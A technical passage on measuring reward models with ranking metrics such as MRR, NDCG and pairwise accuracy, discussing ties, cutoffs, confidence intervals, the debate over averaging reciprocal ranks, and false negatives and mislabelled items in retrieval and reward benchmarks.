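| r/Science | 0.09 | 0.26 to 0.49 | 0.39 |
| r/History | 0.09 | 0.25 to 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MS MARCO | 0.007 | 0.12 to 0.13 | No votes |

On Stack Exchange, a model could raise its MRR from 0.10 to about 0.55 without learning anything about which answers people prefer. Only a score above that requires some agreement with the voters. A score of about 0.55 doesn't prove that a model has mastered relevance either, because a model could also reach it by, for instance, ranking the target first on half of the questions and far down on the rest.

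The last column is probably too low, because the number of real answers varies from question to question. For example, five questions with 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 answers have an average of 3.6, the same as the Stack Exchange test set. A model that ranks only by relevance would score 0.75 on each of the first four questions and 0.29 on the fifth. Its average would be 0.66, not the 0.55 calculated from 3.6 answers, because questions with few answers raise the average more than questions with many answers lower it.

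The real data are similarly uneven. On MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, the training questions have 3.7 answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5.0. Since every question in the filtered data has at least two answers, most must have two or three while a few have dozens. The true level for Stack Exchange lies between 0.55 and 0.75, and averaging H_m / m over all the questions would give the exact value. The chance levels of MRR need less correction, because the related questions contribute a fairly steady number of negatives.

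NDCG is less useful for separating relevance from popularity. In the wine example, with linear gain, a model that put A and B in the top two places in random order would average 0.93 on NDCG and 0.75 on MRR. If all real answers counted the same, its NDCG would be a perfect 1.

### Ties

Reward models sometimes give two candidates the same score. One cause is rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so 3.105 and 3.112 round to the same number. Ties are even more common when a language model judge scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10.

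Suppose A, C and D tie for first place. The reciprocal rank of A could be 1, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on how the software breaks the tie. Many programs keep tied items in their original order, which inflates MRR if the test file lists the correct answers first. A broken reward model that gave every candidate a score of zero would then have a perfect MRR.

The fair solution is to average over all the ways of breaking the tie. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) gives exact formulas for this, so there is no need to shuffle the list thousands of times. The expected reciprocal rank of a tied target is the average over the tied places, which is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61 for a three-way tie for first. For NDCG, each tied candidate gets the average discount of those places, which is 0.71 in the same example. If a model gives all n candidates the same score, the expected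 reciprocal rank is H_n / n, which is the chance level.

Averaging the ranks before taking the reciprocal gives a different result. Ahmad and colleagues point to a ranking function in the Python library SciPy that by default gives tied items their average rank. A would then have rank 2 and a reciprocal rank of 0.5 instead of 0.61.

### Cutoffs

MRR@10 counts only the first ten places, so a target ranked 11th or lower scores 0. NDCG@10 adds up the gains in the first ten places and divides by the highest total possible in ten places. With a cutoff of three, Model X would score 0 on the wine question under the top-upvoted definition, because it ranks A fourth.

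A cutoff at ten changes a good model's MRR little, since each target ranked after tenth place would have had a reciprocal rank of at most 1/11. It affects the chance level more, lowering it to H₁₀ / n. That is 0.07 instead of 0.10 for a list of 44, and 0.003 instead of 0.007 for MS MARCO.

A cutoff affects NDCG more because NDCG discounts lower ranks only gently. Without a cutoff, a single right passage at rank 1,000 still scores 0.10. For one target on MS MARCO, the chance level of NDCG is 0.12 over the whole list and 0.005 over the first ten places. On a list of 44, it falls from 0.27 to 0.10. A cutoff at ten therefore makes NDCG easier to read, but a right answer then adds nothing to the score whether it ranks 11th or last.

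### Confidence intervals

A test uses a sample of questions, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) recommends publishing confidence intervals and suggests the bootstrap where no formula exists. For the Stack Exchange test set, a bootstrap would draw 5,500 questions at random from the 5,500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some questions would appear more than once and others not at all. It would compute MRR on that sample, then repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results would form the 95% confidence interval.

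The sampling unit has to be the question, not the candidate. Fuhr describes a search system tested on 50 queries with ten results each, of which 70% are relevant. Treating the 500 results as independent gives a confidence interval from 0.658 to 0.739. But results for the same query tend to be good or bad together, so the real uncertainty is greater. Likewise, the 240,000 candidates in the Stack Exchange set amount to only 5,500 independent tests.

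The maximum width of the interval can be calculated in advance. Reciprocal ranks lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and the margin of error for MRR over Q questions is at most about 1.96 × 0.5 / √Q. This limit is 0.013 for 5,500 questions, 0.057 for 300, and about 0.1 for 100. A test with only 100 questions is therefore unlikely to distinguish models whose MRRs differ by a few hundredths.

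To compare two models, it is better to resample the differences between their scores. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* does this with 300 queries and 10,000 resamples, subtracting one system's score from the other's on each query before averaging. Some questions are hard for every model, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. The interval for the difference can therefore clearly exclude zero even when the two models' own intervals overlap.

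Comparing many models will make some differences look significant by chance. Ten reward models make 45 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally good. Fuhr suggests dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, which is simple but can miss real differences. None of these methods accounts for wrong labels, because resampling a mislabelled question only repeats the mistake.

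### May reciprocal ranks be averaged?

Some retrieval researchers think nobody should compute MRR. Fuhr compares two systems on three queries. System A puts the first correct result at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and System B puts it at rank 2 every time. System A has the higher MRR (0.58 against 0.50) but the worse average rank (2.33 against 2).

Fuhr's deeper objection is that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, one whose numbers show order but not distance. Going from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the score by 0.5, the same as going from rank 2 to infinity. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, illustrate ordinal scales with the official sweetness classes for sparkling wine. "Brut" is drier than "sec", but the classes are not equal steps apart. On this view, averages require an interval scale like Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals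 the step from 20 to 30. Fuhr would average the ranks themselves instead of their reciprocals.

Ferrante and colleagues propose a conversion that makes the steps between possible scores equal. With a cutoff of three, the possible reciprocal ranks of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They applied the method to several metrics, including MRR and NDCG, on standard search collections. It changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly, but this doesn't show which decisions were right. For a single target in a list without a cutoff, their conversion amounts to averaging the ranks, as Fuhr proposed.

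Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, defends MRR with an analogy. Suppose a university pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. Averaging the job titles would make no sense, but anyone can average the salaries, even though the steps between them are unequal. In Moffat's view, reciprocal ranks are like the salaries. A researcher decides how much each result is worth to the user and may average those values, provided there is a reason for choosing them. Moffat made the same argument in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022), and cites Tetsuya Sakai as having taken this side in 2020.

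The dispute has affected peer review. According to Moffat, the organisers of a European retrieval conference asked senior reviewers in November 2022 to check papers against guidelines that cast doubt on averaging reciprocal ranks.

Moffat is more convincing than Fuhr on whether reciprocal ranks can be averaged. Fuhr's example shows that MRR and average rank can disagree, as measures of different things often do, but it doesn't show that average rank is the right one. Fuhr justifies average rank by the effort of reading down a page of search results, but nobody reads down a reward model's ranking. In best-of-N sampling the user sees only the top answer, so it matters if the correct answer falls from first place to second, but not if it falls further to 40th. This is a reason for reciprocal rank to drop steeply after first place, and Moffat asks for such a reason.

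Average rank would also give great weight to a few failures. On lists of 44, moving one target from last place to first would improve the average as much as moving 43 targets from second place to first.

Fuhr's warning still applies to how people read the result. A model that ranks the target first on half of the questions and last of 44 on the other half has an MRR of 0.51, almost the same as the 0.5 for a model that always ranks it second. Publishing the share of targets in first place and the median rank alongside MRR would distinguish these cases, and publishing the rank for every question would let readers compute whichever average they prefer.

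## What ranks show that pairwise accuracy hides

A ranked list contains many pairwise comparisons. If a list has one target answer and N negatives, and the target has rank r, then r − 1 negatives scored higher than the target. The target therefore wins this share of its pairs:

share of pairs won = 1 − (r − 1)/N

A target ranked third in a list with 40 negatives scores above 38 of them and below two. Its pairwise accuracy is 95%, but its reciprocal rank is only 0.33. The table gives more examples for the same list. With a single target at rank r, NDCG is 1/log₂(r + 1).

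| Rank of target | Pairs won | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 80% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 21 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 41 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Every lost pair lowers pairwise accuracy by the same 2.5 points, wherever it occurs in the list. Researchers on recommender systems call the share of pairs won the AUC (area under the curve). *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* points out that moving the right item from position 101 to 100 improves AUC as much as moving it from second place to first. MRR and NDCG increase far more when the item moves from second place to first than when it moves up one place anywhere lower in the list.

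Pairwise accuracy on a question falls by the same amount for each place the correct answer drops in the ranking. When all lists are the same length, average pairwise accuracy therefore puts reward models in the same order as average rank, the measure Fuhr prefers to MRR.

### Two models that win the same number of pairs

Suppose Model A ranks the target first on one question and ninth on another, while Model B ranks it fifth on both. With 40 negatives per question, Model A wins 100% and 80% of its pairs and Model B wins 90% both times, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 90%. Their MRRs are far apart:

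- Model A: (1 + 1/9) / 2 = 0.56
- Model B: (1/5 + 1/5) / 2 = 0.20

Model A is clearly preferable for best-of-N sampling because it selects the target answer on one of the two questions, while Model B selects it on neither.

Model B can be preferable when the reward model only produces a shortlist for a slower, more careful judge. For searches followed by a reranking step, *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) suggests counting how many of the right items are passed on, regardless of order. On a shortlist of five, Model B includes the target both times and Model A only once. This advantage is narrow: on a shortlist of four or fewer, Model A includes the target once and Model B never does, and on a shortlist of nine or more, both always include it.

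The choice is less clear for RLHF, where the training algorithm uses the scores of all the sampled answers. It depends on whether either metric predicts training results.

The gap between two models with the same pairwise accuracy can be even wider. A model that wins 90% of pairs against 40 negatives ranks the target fifth on average. Its MRR can be anywhere from 0.20, if the target is fifth every time, to 0.90, if the target is first on 90% of questions and last on the rest.

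A model can also have higher pairwise accuracy than another model but a lower MRR. Suppose Model C always ranks the target third. Its pairwise accuracy is 95%, five points higher than Model A's, but its MRR is 0.33, compared with 0.56 for Model A.

### How the length of the list matters

With only one negative, the correct answer ranks either first or second, so MRR equals 0.5 plus half the pairwise accuracy. Computing MRR on a two-answer test adds no information beyond pairwise accuracy. Rendle (2019) found a similar problem in tests of recommender systems, where researchers often save time by ranking the right items against a small random sample of the others. The metrics differ less as the sample gets smaller, and with a very small sample they all reduce to AUC.

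Sampling negatives to save computing time changes what the test measures and can reverse the order of two models. On the full lists of 40 negatives, Model A has an MRR of 0.56 and Model C has 0.33. If a test builder kept one random negative from each list, Model C would lead with an expected MRR of 0.975, against 0.95 for Model A.

Adding easy negatives raises pairwise accuracy without changing the correct answer's rank. Suppose someone expands a list from 40 negatives to 1,000 with answers that no model would mistake for the right one. A correct answer ranked third stays third, but the share of pairs it wins rises from 95% to 99.8%. High pairwise accuracy on a long list may therefore reflect the easy negatives more than the reward model's quality.

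### From an error rate to an expected rank

How high does pairwise accuracy have to be for the target to come near the top? Suppose each negative outscores the target with probability q, independently of the others. The number of negatives above the target, k, then follows the binomial distribution, and the expected reciprocal rank is the sum, over k from 0 to N, of

1/(k + 1) × C(N, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

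where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k negatives out of N. Since C(N, k)/(k + 1) equals C(N + 1, k + 1)/(N + 1), each term is 1/((N + 1)q) times the probability of exactly k + 1 successes in N + 1 tries. Together, those probabilities cover every outcome except no success at all. The sum is therefore

expected reciprocal rank = (1 − (1 − q)^(N+1)) / ((N + 1)q)

The chance that the target comes first is (1 − q)^N. For 40 negatives, the results are:

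| Pairs won | q | Expected reciprocal rank | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.82 | 67% |

A four-point gain in pairwise accuracy, from 95% to 99%, nearly doubles MRR and makes the correct answer about five times as likely to rank first.

However, real errors are not independent, and the formula is wrong even for a model that guesses. With q at 0.5 it gives 0.05, while the true chance level for 41 candidates is 0.10. All 40 comparisons use the same target score, so if a guessing model happens to give the target a high score, the target ranks above nearly all the negatives.

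Differences in q between questions raise expected MRR above the formula's value. Suppose q is 0.01 on half of the questions and 0.09 on the other half. Pairwise accuracy is still 95%, but expected MRR is 0.54 instead of 0.43, because it rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones.

Differences between negatives have the opposite effect. In the wine example, the boiling-water advice for a cotton tablecloth is much more likely to beat the real answer than the advice on shrinking jumpers is. If one negative in each list of 40 always beat the target and the other 39 never did, the model would win 97.5% of its pairs but never rank the target first, and its MRR would be 0.50. If each negative instead had an independent 2.5% chance of beating the target, the MRR would be 0.63 and the target would rank first 36% of the time.

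The formula therefore provides a reference point rather than a forecast. An MRR well above it suggests that the failures are concentrated on a few questions. An MRR below it suggests that a few negatives in each list cause most of the ranking errors, and those negatives are the ones worth reading.

### Results with four answers per question

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, report pairwise and best-of-N accuracy on the same lists, so their results can be used to check the independence assumption. They had language models write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 prompts, then write new versions of each prompt so that each answer was the right one for one version. For a prompt about armed robbery, for example, a terse legal definition suits someone drafting court documents, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

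The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the right answer higher in 70.0% of pairs. It ranked the right answer above all three others on 49% of prompts, compared with the 0.70³ = 34% expected if its errors were independent. At the low end, RM-Mistral-7B scored the right answer higher in 50.0% of pairs and ranked it first on 25.2% of prompts, about twice the 12.5% expected with independent errors.

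RM-Mistral-7B's result is what a random order would give. In a random order, the target beats the first negative half of the time. A target that has beaten one negative probably has a fairly high score, so it beats the second with probability 2/3 and, if it wins again, the third with probability 3/4. It therefore beats all three with probability 1/4. A model that ignored the prompt and always scored the same style highest would get the same 50% and 25%, since its top-scoring answer is right for one version in four.

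Sorting Zhou and Li's 24 model configurations by pairwise accuracy gives almost the same order as sorting them by best-of-four accuracy, so pairwise accuracy hides very little about which model is better in this benchmark. Only four pairs of neighbours swap places, and the models in each pair differ by at most 1.7 points in pairwise accuracy. With only three negatives, the two measures can disagree much less than they could with 40.

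They can still disagree. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, tested vision-language reward models, which score answers to questions about images or videos. Their video test has 495 questions with four answers each, ranked on the basis of about 94,000 human comparisons. Two of the models finished in opposite orders:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
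|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 74.4% | 46.7% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 74.0% | 48.7% |

One likely reason is that the pairwise figure seems to cover all six pairs among the four answers, since it closely tracks a rank correlation over the whole list. Three of those pairs don't include the best answer, so a model can gain accuracy by ordering the other three answers correctly, which doesn't help it pick the best one.

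The gaps are small, however. Two percentage points on 495 questions is about ten questions. A lead of ten would be statistically significant only if there were at most 26 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There are probably more, since each model fails on about half of the test. The result shows that the order can reverse, but it is weak evidence that IXC-2.5-Reward is better at picking the best answer.

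A larger reversal in the same results may be an artefact of ties. R1-Reward has lower pairwise accuracy than InternVL3-8B (68.4% against 71.6%) but higher best-of-four accuracy (44.8% against 40.4%). Both models compared answers two at a time, and Yang and colleagues scored each answer by its number of wins, so answers could easily tie. R1-Reward scores higher on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that can allow for ties (0.496 against 0.466).

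The training method may also favour one kind of test. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B in two ways. The first version read all the answers together and learned to give the best one the highest score. The second scored each answer separately and learned from pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The first version did better on both four-answer tests, by 9.2 and 6.9 points, while the second did better on three of the four pairwise tests. The tests contain different questions, so the number of answers may not be the only cause of this difference.

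### Results with 256 answers per question

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, used much longer lists. They chose 100 varied prompts from Anthropic-Helpful, a public set of conversations with human preferences, and had the chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat answer each prompt 256 times. GPT-4 scored each answer ten times on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers treated the average as the answer's true quality. They tested ten reward models, five of them public and five their own.

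To compute MRR, Rosset and colleagues look up the rank of the voters' favourite answer in the reward model's list. Chen and colleagues do the reverse, looking up the rank of the reward model's top answer in GPT-4's list. If that answer is fourth in GPT-4's list, the reciprocal rank is 0.25, wherever the reward model ranked GPT-4's top answer. This measures how good an answer the user would get from best-of-256 sampling. Their NDCG uses the same rank but discounts lower positions less steeply.

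| Reward model | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Accuracy on pairs of the ranked answers | NDCG | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 77.4% | 0.289 | 0.138 |
| RMv1-7B | 75.0% | 73.3% | 0.265 | 0.121 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 76.7% | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| RM5H-7B | 74.3% | 76.2% | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 42.8% | 0.190 | 0.047 |

RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy on the human-labelled pairs and the lowest NDCG and MRR of all ten models. Starling-7B had the highest NDCG and MRR, although seven of the other nine models beat it on the human-labelled pairs.

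The human-labelled pairs contain different answers from the ranked lists, so this result doesn't prove that pairwise accuracy misses what ranks reveal. RAFT-3B's developers trained it specifically for Anthropic-Helpful, and Chen and colleagues suspect that test data leaked into its training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns more generally that accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those the reward model will score. On pairs drawn from the ranked answers, RAFT-3B's accuracy was only 42.8%, so a pairwise test on those answers would also have revealed its poor performance.

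Even that figure is puzzling, because RAFT-3B is very unlikely to have ranked the answers backwards. Its top half contained 68% of GPT-4's top 64 answers, where chance would give 50%.

Deberta-0.3B is a better example of what pairwise accuracy hides. It had the second-highest accuracy of the ten models on pairs of the ranked answers, 3.4 points above RMv1-7B, but its MRR was less than half of RMv1-7B's. It seems to separate good answers from bad ones across the whole list but to be poor at picking the top one. However, there were only 100 prompts, and each can add up to 0.01 to MRR, so seven prompts could account for the entire gap.

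### The case against MRR and NDCG

Chen and colleagues don't recommend either ranking metric. When they repeated the calculation with each reward model's second pick in place of its first, the order of the models changed a lot. RM5H-7B rose from ninth to second on MRR and from seventh to second on NDCG. RMEns-3x7B, an ensemble of three of their models, fell from second to sixth on both. They argue that a dependable measure should not change so much between first and second picks, and conclude that a single answer is too unstable to judge a reward model by.

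An alternative metric, RETA, averages over many answers. It takes the top quarter of the reward model's list, averages GPT-4's scores for those answers, and divides by the average score of all the answers to the prompt. A random order scores 1, and ranking by GPT-4's own scores gives 1.184. Starling-7B is still first at 1.063, but Deberta-0.3B moves up to second at 1.061.

Chen and colleagues support RETA by showing that it agrees well with how often the top 64 of 256 answers beat GPT-4's own answer. Some agreement is expected because RETA also averages over the top quarter, which is the same 64 answers. Neither measure can reveal that a model's first choice is bad if its top quarter is good on average.

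Some of the models do seem to have this fault. When Chen and colleagues narrowed the average from the top quarter to smaller and smaller fractions, the scores of RM5H-7B, Deberta-0.3B and Ziya-7B began to fall. The highest of 256 scores often overrates its answer, and best-of-N sampling shows the user that answer. RM5H-7B's low MRR may therefore reflect a real weakness that doesn't show in its second picks or in RETA.

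Much of the change in the models' order may also be due to chance. RM5H-7B's MRR rose from 0.051 to 0.094 with second picks, but different results on five prompts could explain that rise. The models ranked second to sixth by second picks differ in MRR by only 0.022, a gap that about two prompts could produce.

GPT-4's scores add to the instability because they often tie. When its own second picks are used as the correct answers, GPT-4 should have an MRR of 0.5 and an NDCG of 0.63, but it has 0.725 and 0.797. These are the exact values it would get if its top two answers tied for first place on 45 of the 100 prompts.

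### Does the objection apply to labelled negatives?

The objection is weaker when most answers in the list are clearly wrong. Among 256 answers from the same chatbot, the best and second-best may be equally useful, yet ranking the second-best first can halve the reciprocal rank. In the wine example, ranking the boiling-water advice above the real answer also halves the reciprocal rank, but following that advice would ruin the jumper.

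A large test set, such as the 5,500 questions from Stack Exchange, also leaves much less to chance than 100 prompts do.

The objection does apply to the order of the real answers. A Stack Exchange question with answers at 21, 20 and 5 upvotes passes Rosset and colleagues' filter because the third answer is far enough behind. The 21-vote answer is the target, so a model that ranks the 20-vote answer first and the target second gets a reciprocal rank of 0.5, even though the two answers are nearly tied. NDCG largely avoids this problem because every real answer counts toward the score. If the gain is the logarithm of the votes, the same swap lowers NDCG only to 0.997.

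A test builder can check how much this matters by recomputing MRR with the second-most-upvoted answer as the target. If that changes how the reward models rank against each other, their differences in MRR probably reflect voters' tastes among good answers more than the models' ability to reject wrong ones.

A good answer mislabelled as wrong causes a similar problem. A model that ranks it first and the target second again gets a reciprocal rank of 0.5, although the user would have received a good answer. NDCG doesn't help in this case, because the mislabelled answer has a gain of zero.

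## Checking that the negatives are really wrong

Rosset and colleagues labelled the hard negatives in their test lists as wrong without anyone reading them. The label depends only on which question the answer was posted under, so an answer posted under a different question counts as wrong even if it answers the question being tested well.

Suppose the search for questions like the one about wine and wool also returns "How do I get red wine out of a silk scarf?" One answer there is "Blot it and take it to a dry cleaner the same day." That is good advice for a wool jumper too, and arguably better than the real answer about the dry cleaner, which leaves out the blotting. It would therefore be a false negative in the jumper question's candidate list. A similarity threshold may not exclude it, because the threshold compares only the questions.

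MS MARCO has false negatives for another reason. Its annotators saw only the few passages per question that Bing had selected, so nobody has judged most of the BM25 negatives. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (Cai, Ai and colleagues, 2022) calls this pooling bias.

Using a better retriever to find negatives can produce more false negatives. Cai and colleagues compared BM25 with RepBERT, an embedding-based retriever whose top 1,000 passages include the labelled one 15% more often. But a reranker trained on RepBERT's negatives had an MRR 9% lower than one trained on BM25's. They think this is because RepBERT finds more good passages that nobody has labelled, and the reranker then learns to rank them lower.

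### What people thought of 422 pairs

Rosset and colleagues checked a sample of their related-question negatives by showing annotators 422 pairs, each made up of a question's top-upvoted answer and an answer to a related question. The annotators marked their preference on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. They preferred the top-upvoted answer in 73.9% of the pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in 93.1%.

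People therefore chose the "wrong" answer about 110 times. Some of those negatives may have been good answers, but the target may also have been poor, or the annotator may have made a mistake.

Weak targets seem to explain a good part of the losses. When ChatGPT's answer replaced the top-upvoted one, it lost to the same negatives 14.5% of the time, down from 26%. In a separate comparison of 556 pairs, annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the top-upvoted one 57% of the time. ChatGPT may have won some of these comparisons because of its fluent style, so the figures don't prove that its answers were more useful.

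There is also evidence that annotators make mistakes. Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT split its own answers into claims, falsify the claims one by one and reassemble the text. Annotators preferred the falsified version in 25.5% of pairs, while GPT-4 did so in 6.8%. A false claim inserted into an answer is harder to notice than an answer to a different question, so the annotators' error rate on the 422 pairs was probably lower, though unlikely to be zero.

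The missing tie option adds more noise. If annotators had no real preference in 52% of the pairs and guessed on those, but chose the target in the rest, the result would still be 74%. In that case, no negative would be better than its target, although many could be as good.

The false-negative rate could therefore be anywhere from a few percent to more than a quarter. Annotators also scored each answer from 1 to 10. Those scores could have narrowed the range, but the published figure is only the average gap between the two answers (2.4 points), which doesn't show how many negatives scored well.

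### What this means for a high MRR

A 26% loss rate sounds tolerable until there are 40 negatives in the list. If each one beat the target 26% of the time, independently of the others, the formula for expected reciprocal rank would give

(1 − 0.74⁴¹) / (41 × 0.26) = 0.09

A ranking by the annotators' taste would then have an MRR of only about 0.09, no better than a random order.

The true MRR is probably higher than the formula gives, because a weak target loses to many negatives at once, so the losses are concentrated on a few questions. In the extreme case, the target would beat every negative on 74% of the questions and lose to every negative on the rest, for an MRR of 0.75. As a rough check, the formula gives an MRR of 0.33 for GPT-4's loss rate of 6.9%, but GPT-4's MRR was 0.455 when it ranked the Stack Exchange lists. The 422 negatives may also be stronger than those in the test lists,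 if Rosset and colleagues drew them in proportion to upvotes as they did for training.

Their best reward model had an MRR of 0.75 on the same lists. That equals the annotators' most favourable case, so the model very likely agrees with the labels more closely than people do. If most of the 26% was annotator error, the model is the better judge. But if many of the negatives were good answers, it has learned to recognise which question an answer was written for, rather than which answer a reader would want. A high MRR on unchecked labels doesn't show which explanation is right.

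### How often answers from related threads fit

Two contests for question-answering systems provide the kind of direct judgements that the 422 pairs lack. In *SemEval-2016 Task 3*, Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues (2019) took questions from the Qatar Living forum and used Google to find related threads there. They kept ten threads per question and the first ten comments in each, then had crowd workers judge all 100 comments against the original question. A comment counted as "Good" if any of it directly answered at least one part of the question.

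In the 2016 data, 9.9% of comments from related threads (3,836 of 38,690) were good answers to the original question. *SemEval-2017 Task 3* (2019) added 88 new questions, for which the share was only 2.8% (246 of 8,800). One good comment repeats an insurer's rules on how long foreigners may drive in Qatar on various licences, which answers almost any question about driving there on a licence from home.

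Even the lower rate matters in a long list. With 40 negatives, 2.8% is about one false negative per question and 9.9% is about four. If these are all as good as the target, a model that judged quality perfectly could only order them and the target at random. Its expected reciprocal rank would be 0.75 with one false negative and 0.46 with four. Scoring higher would require guessing which of the good answers is labeled correct.

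The Qatar Living rates may not hold for Stack Exchange. Nakov and colleagues did not remove paraphrases, and crowd workers judged 9.7% of the related questions in the 2016 data, and 2.7% in the 2017 data, to be near-perfect matches for the original. A similarity threshold should remove most of these matches. But Qatar Living comments are often jokes, thanks or chat, and in 2016 only 37% of the judged comments were good answers even to the question they were posted under. Stack Exchange answers are more likely to be real answers, and so more likely to fit a neighbouring question as well.

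### False negatives in search data

In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for false negatives in the training data of search models. They gave GPT-4o-mini each question with its labelled passages and hard negatives, then used the more expensive GPT-4o to recheck wherever GPT-4o-mini flagged a possible false negative. The table gives the share of questions for which GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative, calculated from the paper's counts.

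| Dataset | Task | Questions with a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web search | 67% |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 33% |
| Natural Questions | Google searches answered from Wikipedia | 33% |
| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 12% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need two Wikipedia articles | 6% |
| SciDocsRR | Finding related scientific papers | 3% |

For MS MARCO, the paper's text gives "a maximum of 56%", which doesn't match the counts, but the share of questions with false negatives is very high either way. Each question had 25 hard negatives. Across all the datasets, an affected question had about two false negatives on average, so roughly one in twenty of the MS MARCO negatives was a right answer. The lists used to test reward models on MS MARCO have about 1,000 passages, and most of these lists probably contain several false negatives.

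Some MS MARCO queries are so vague that many passages fit. For "name meaning yin and yang", the labelled passage and the false negatives all explain the term in slightly different ways, so no model could predict which one the annotator marked.

GPT-4o makes mistakes too. One HotpotQA question asks which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is about food, and GPT-4o accepted passages about two other food magazines. Thakur and colleagues had three people judge 670 question-negative pairs, then measured the models' agreement with them using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.39 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32. The rates in the table are therefore estimates, and a test builder shouldn't let GPT-4o change labels without some human checking.

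### What relabelling does to scores

Thakur and colleagues then trained a small retriever, E5, on the original data and on three corrected versions. They measured NDCG over the first ten results, averaged over 16 search benchmarks:

| Training data | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.508 |
| Affected questions removed | 0.506 |
| Only the false negatives removed | 0.511 |
| False negatives relabelled as right | 0.515 |

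Relabelling helped more on the seven benchmarks unlike anything in the training data, raising the score from 0.425 to 0.445. A reranker improved about as much as E5, from 0.575 to 0.583 over all 16 benchmarks and from 0.479 to 0.497 on those seven. Dropping the affected questions didn't help, perhaps because it discards two thirds of MS MARCO.

These scores come from models trained on corrected labels and tested on benchmarks whose labels were unchanged. They suggest that GPT-4o's corrections are right more often than not, since bad corrections would be unlikely to improve the models. They don't show how much correcting the benchmark labels would change a reward model's score.

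Relabelling does not require a large commercial model. *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (Fitte-Rey, Amrouche and Deveaud, 2025) describes training open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 hand-checked examples to grade web pages from 1 to 4. The researchers used the grades to correct automatically chosen negatives, and the ranking models trained on the corrected data improved. In a reward-model test, grades can also serve directly as gains in NDCG.

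### Finding wrong labels from the models' own answers

Another approach looks for wrong labels using the answers that models have already given on a benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test reward models and judges. A label is probably wrong if the strongest models disagree with it while weak models agree with it.

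Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, makes this precise. The probability that a model agrees with the label is

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with d = 1, so that agreement rises with ability, and once with d = 0, so that it falls. They flag the item if the falling curve fits better.

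The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those that could be fitted. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, excluding debatable ones. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after comparing arguments from several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share would go unnoticed. The method also can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard question to which strong models give the same wrong answer.

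Land and Bikel read the worst cases themselves, including some from LLMBar-Neighbor, a set of 134 pairs that Zeng and colleagues built from neighbouring instructions. Its labels depend only on whether an answer fits the topic, so a fabricated answer can be labelled right if it is on topic. In one pair, a user asks why 3D prints come loose during printing. The answer labelled right includes the advice "use a smooth printing surface". The answer labelled wrong, apparently written for a question about warping, recommends glue, a hotter print bed and a wider base layer, all of which would also solve this user's problem.

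They flagged 4.0% to 6.7% of the pairs in each LLMBar subset. In Neighbor, that would be five to nine of the 134 pairs, even though Zeng and colleagues had read them all. The rate was higher, at 17.8% (8 of 45), in a subset of RewardBench labelled by GPT-4's scores rather than by topic fit.

Wrong labels can also help identify suspicious scores. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label 78% of the time, while other reward models averaged 38%. Skywork's training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data is not public.

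### A procedure for checking a test

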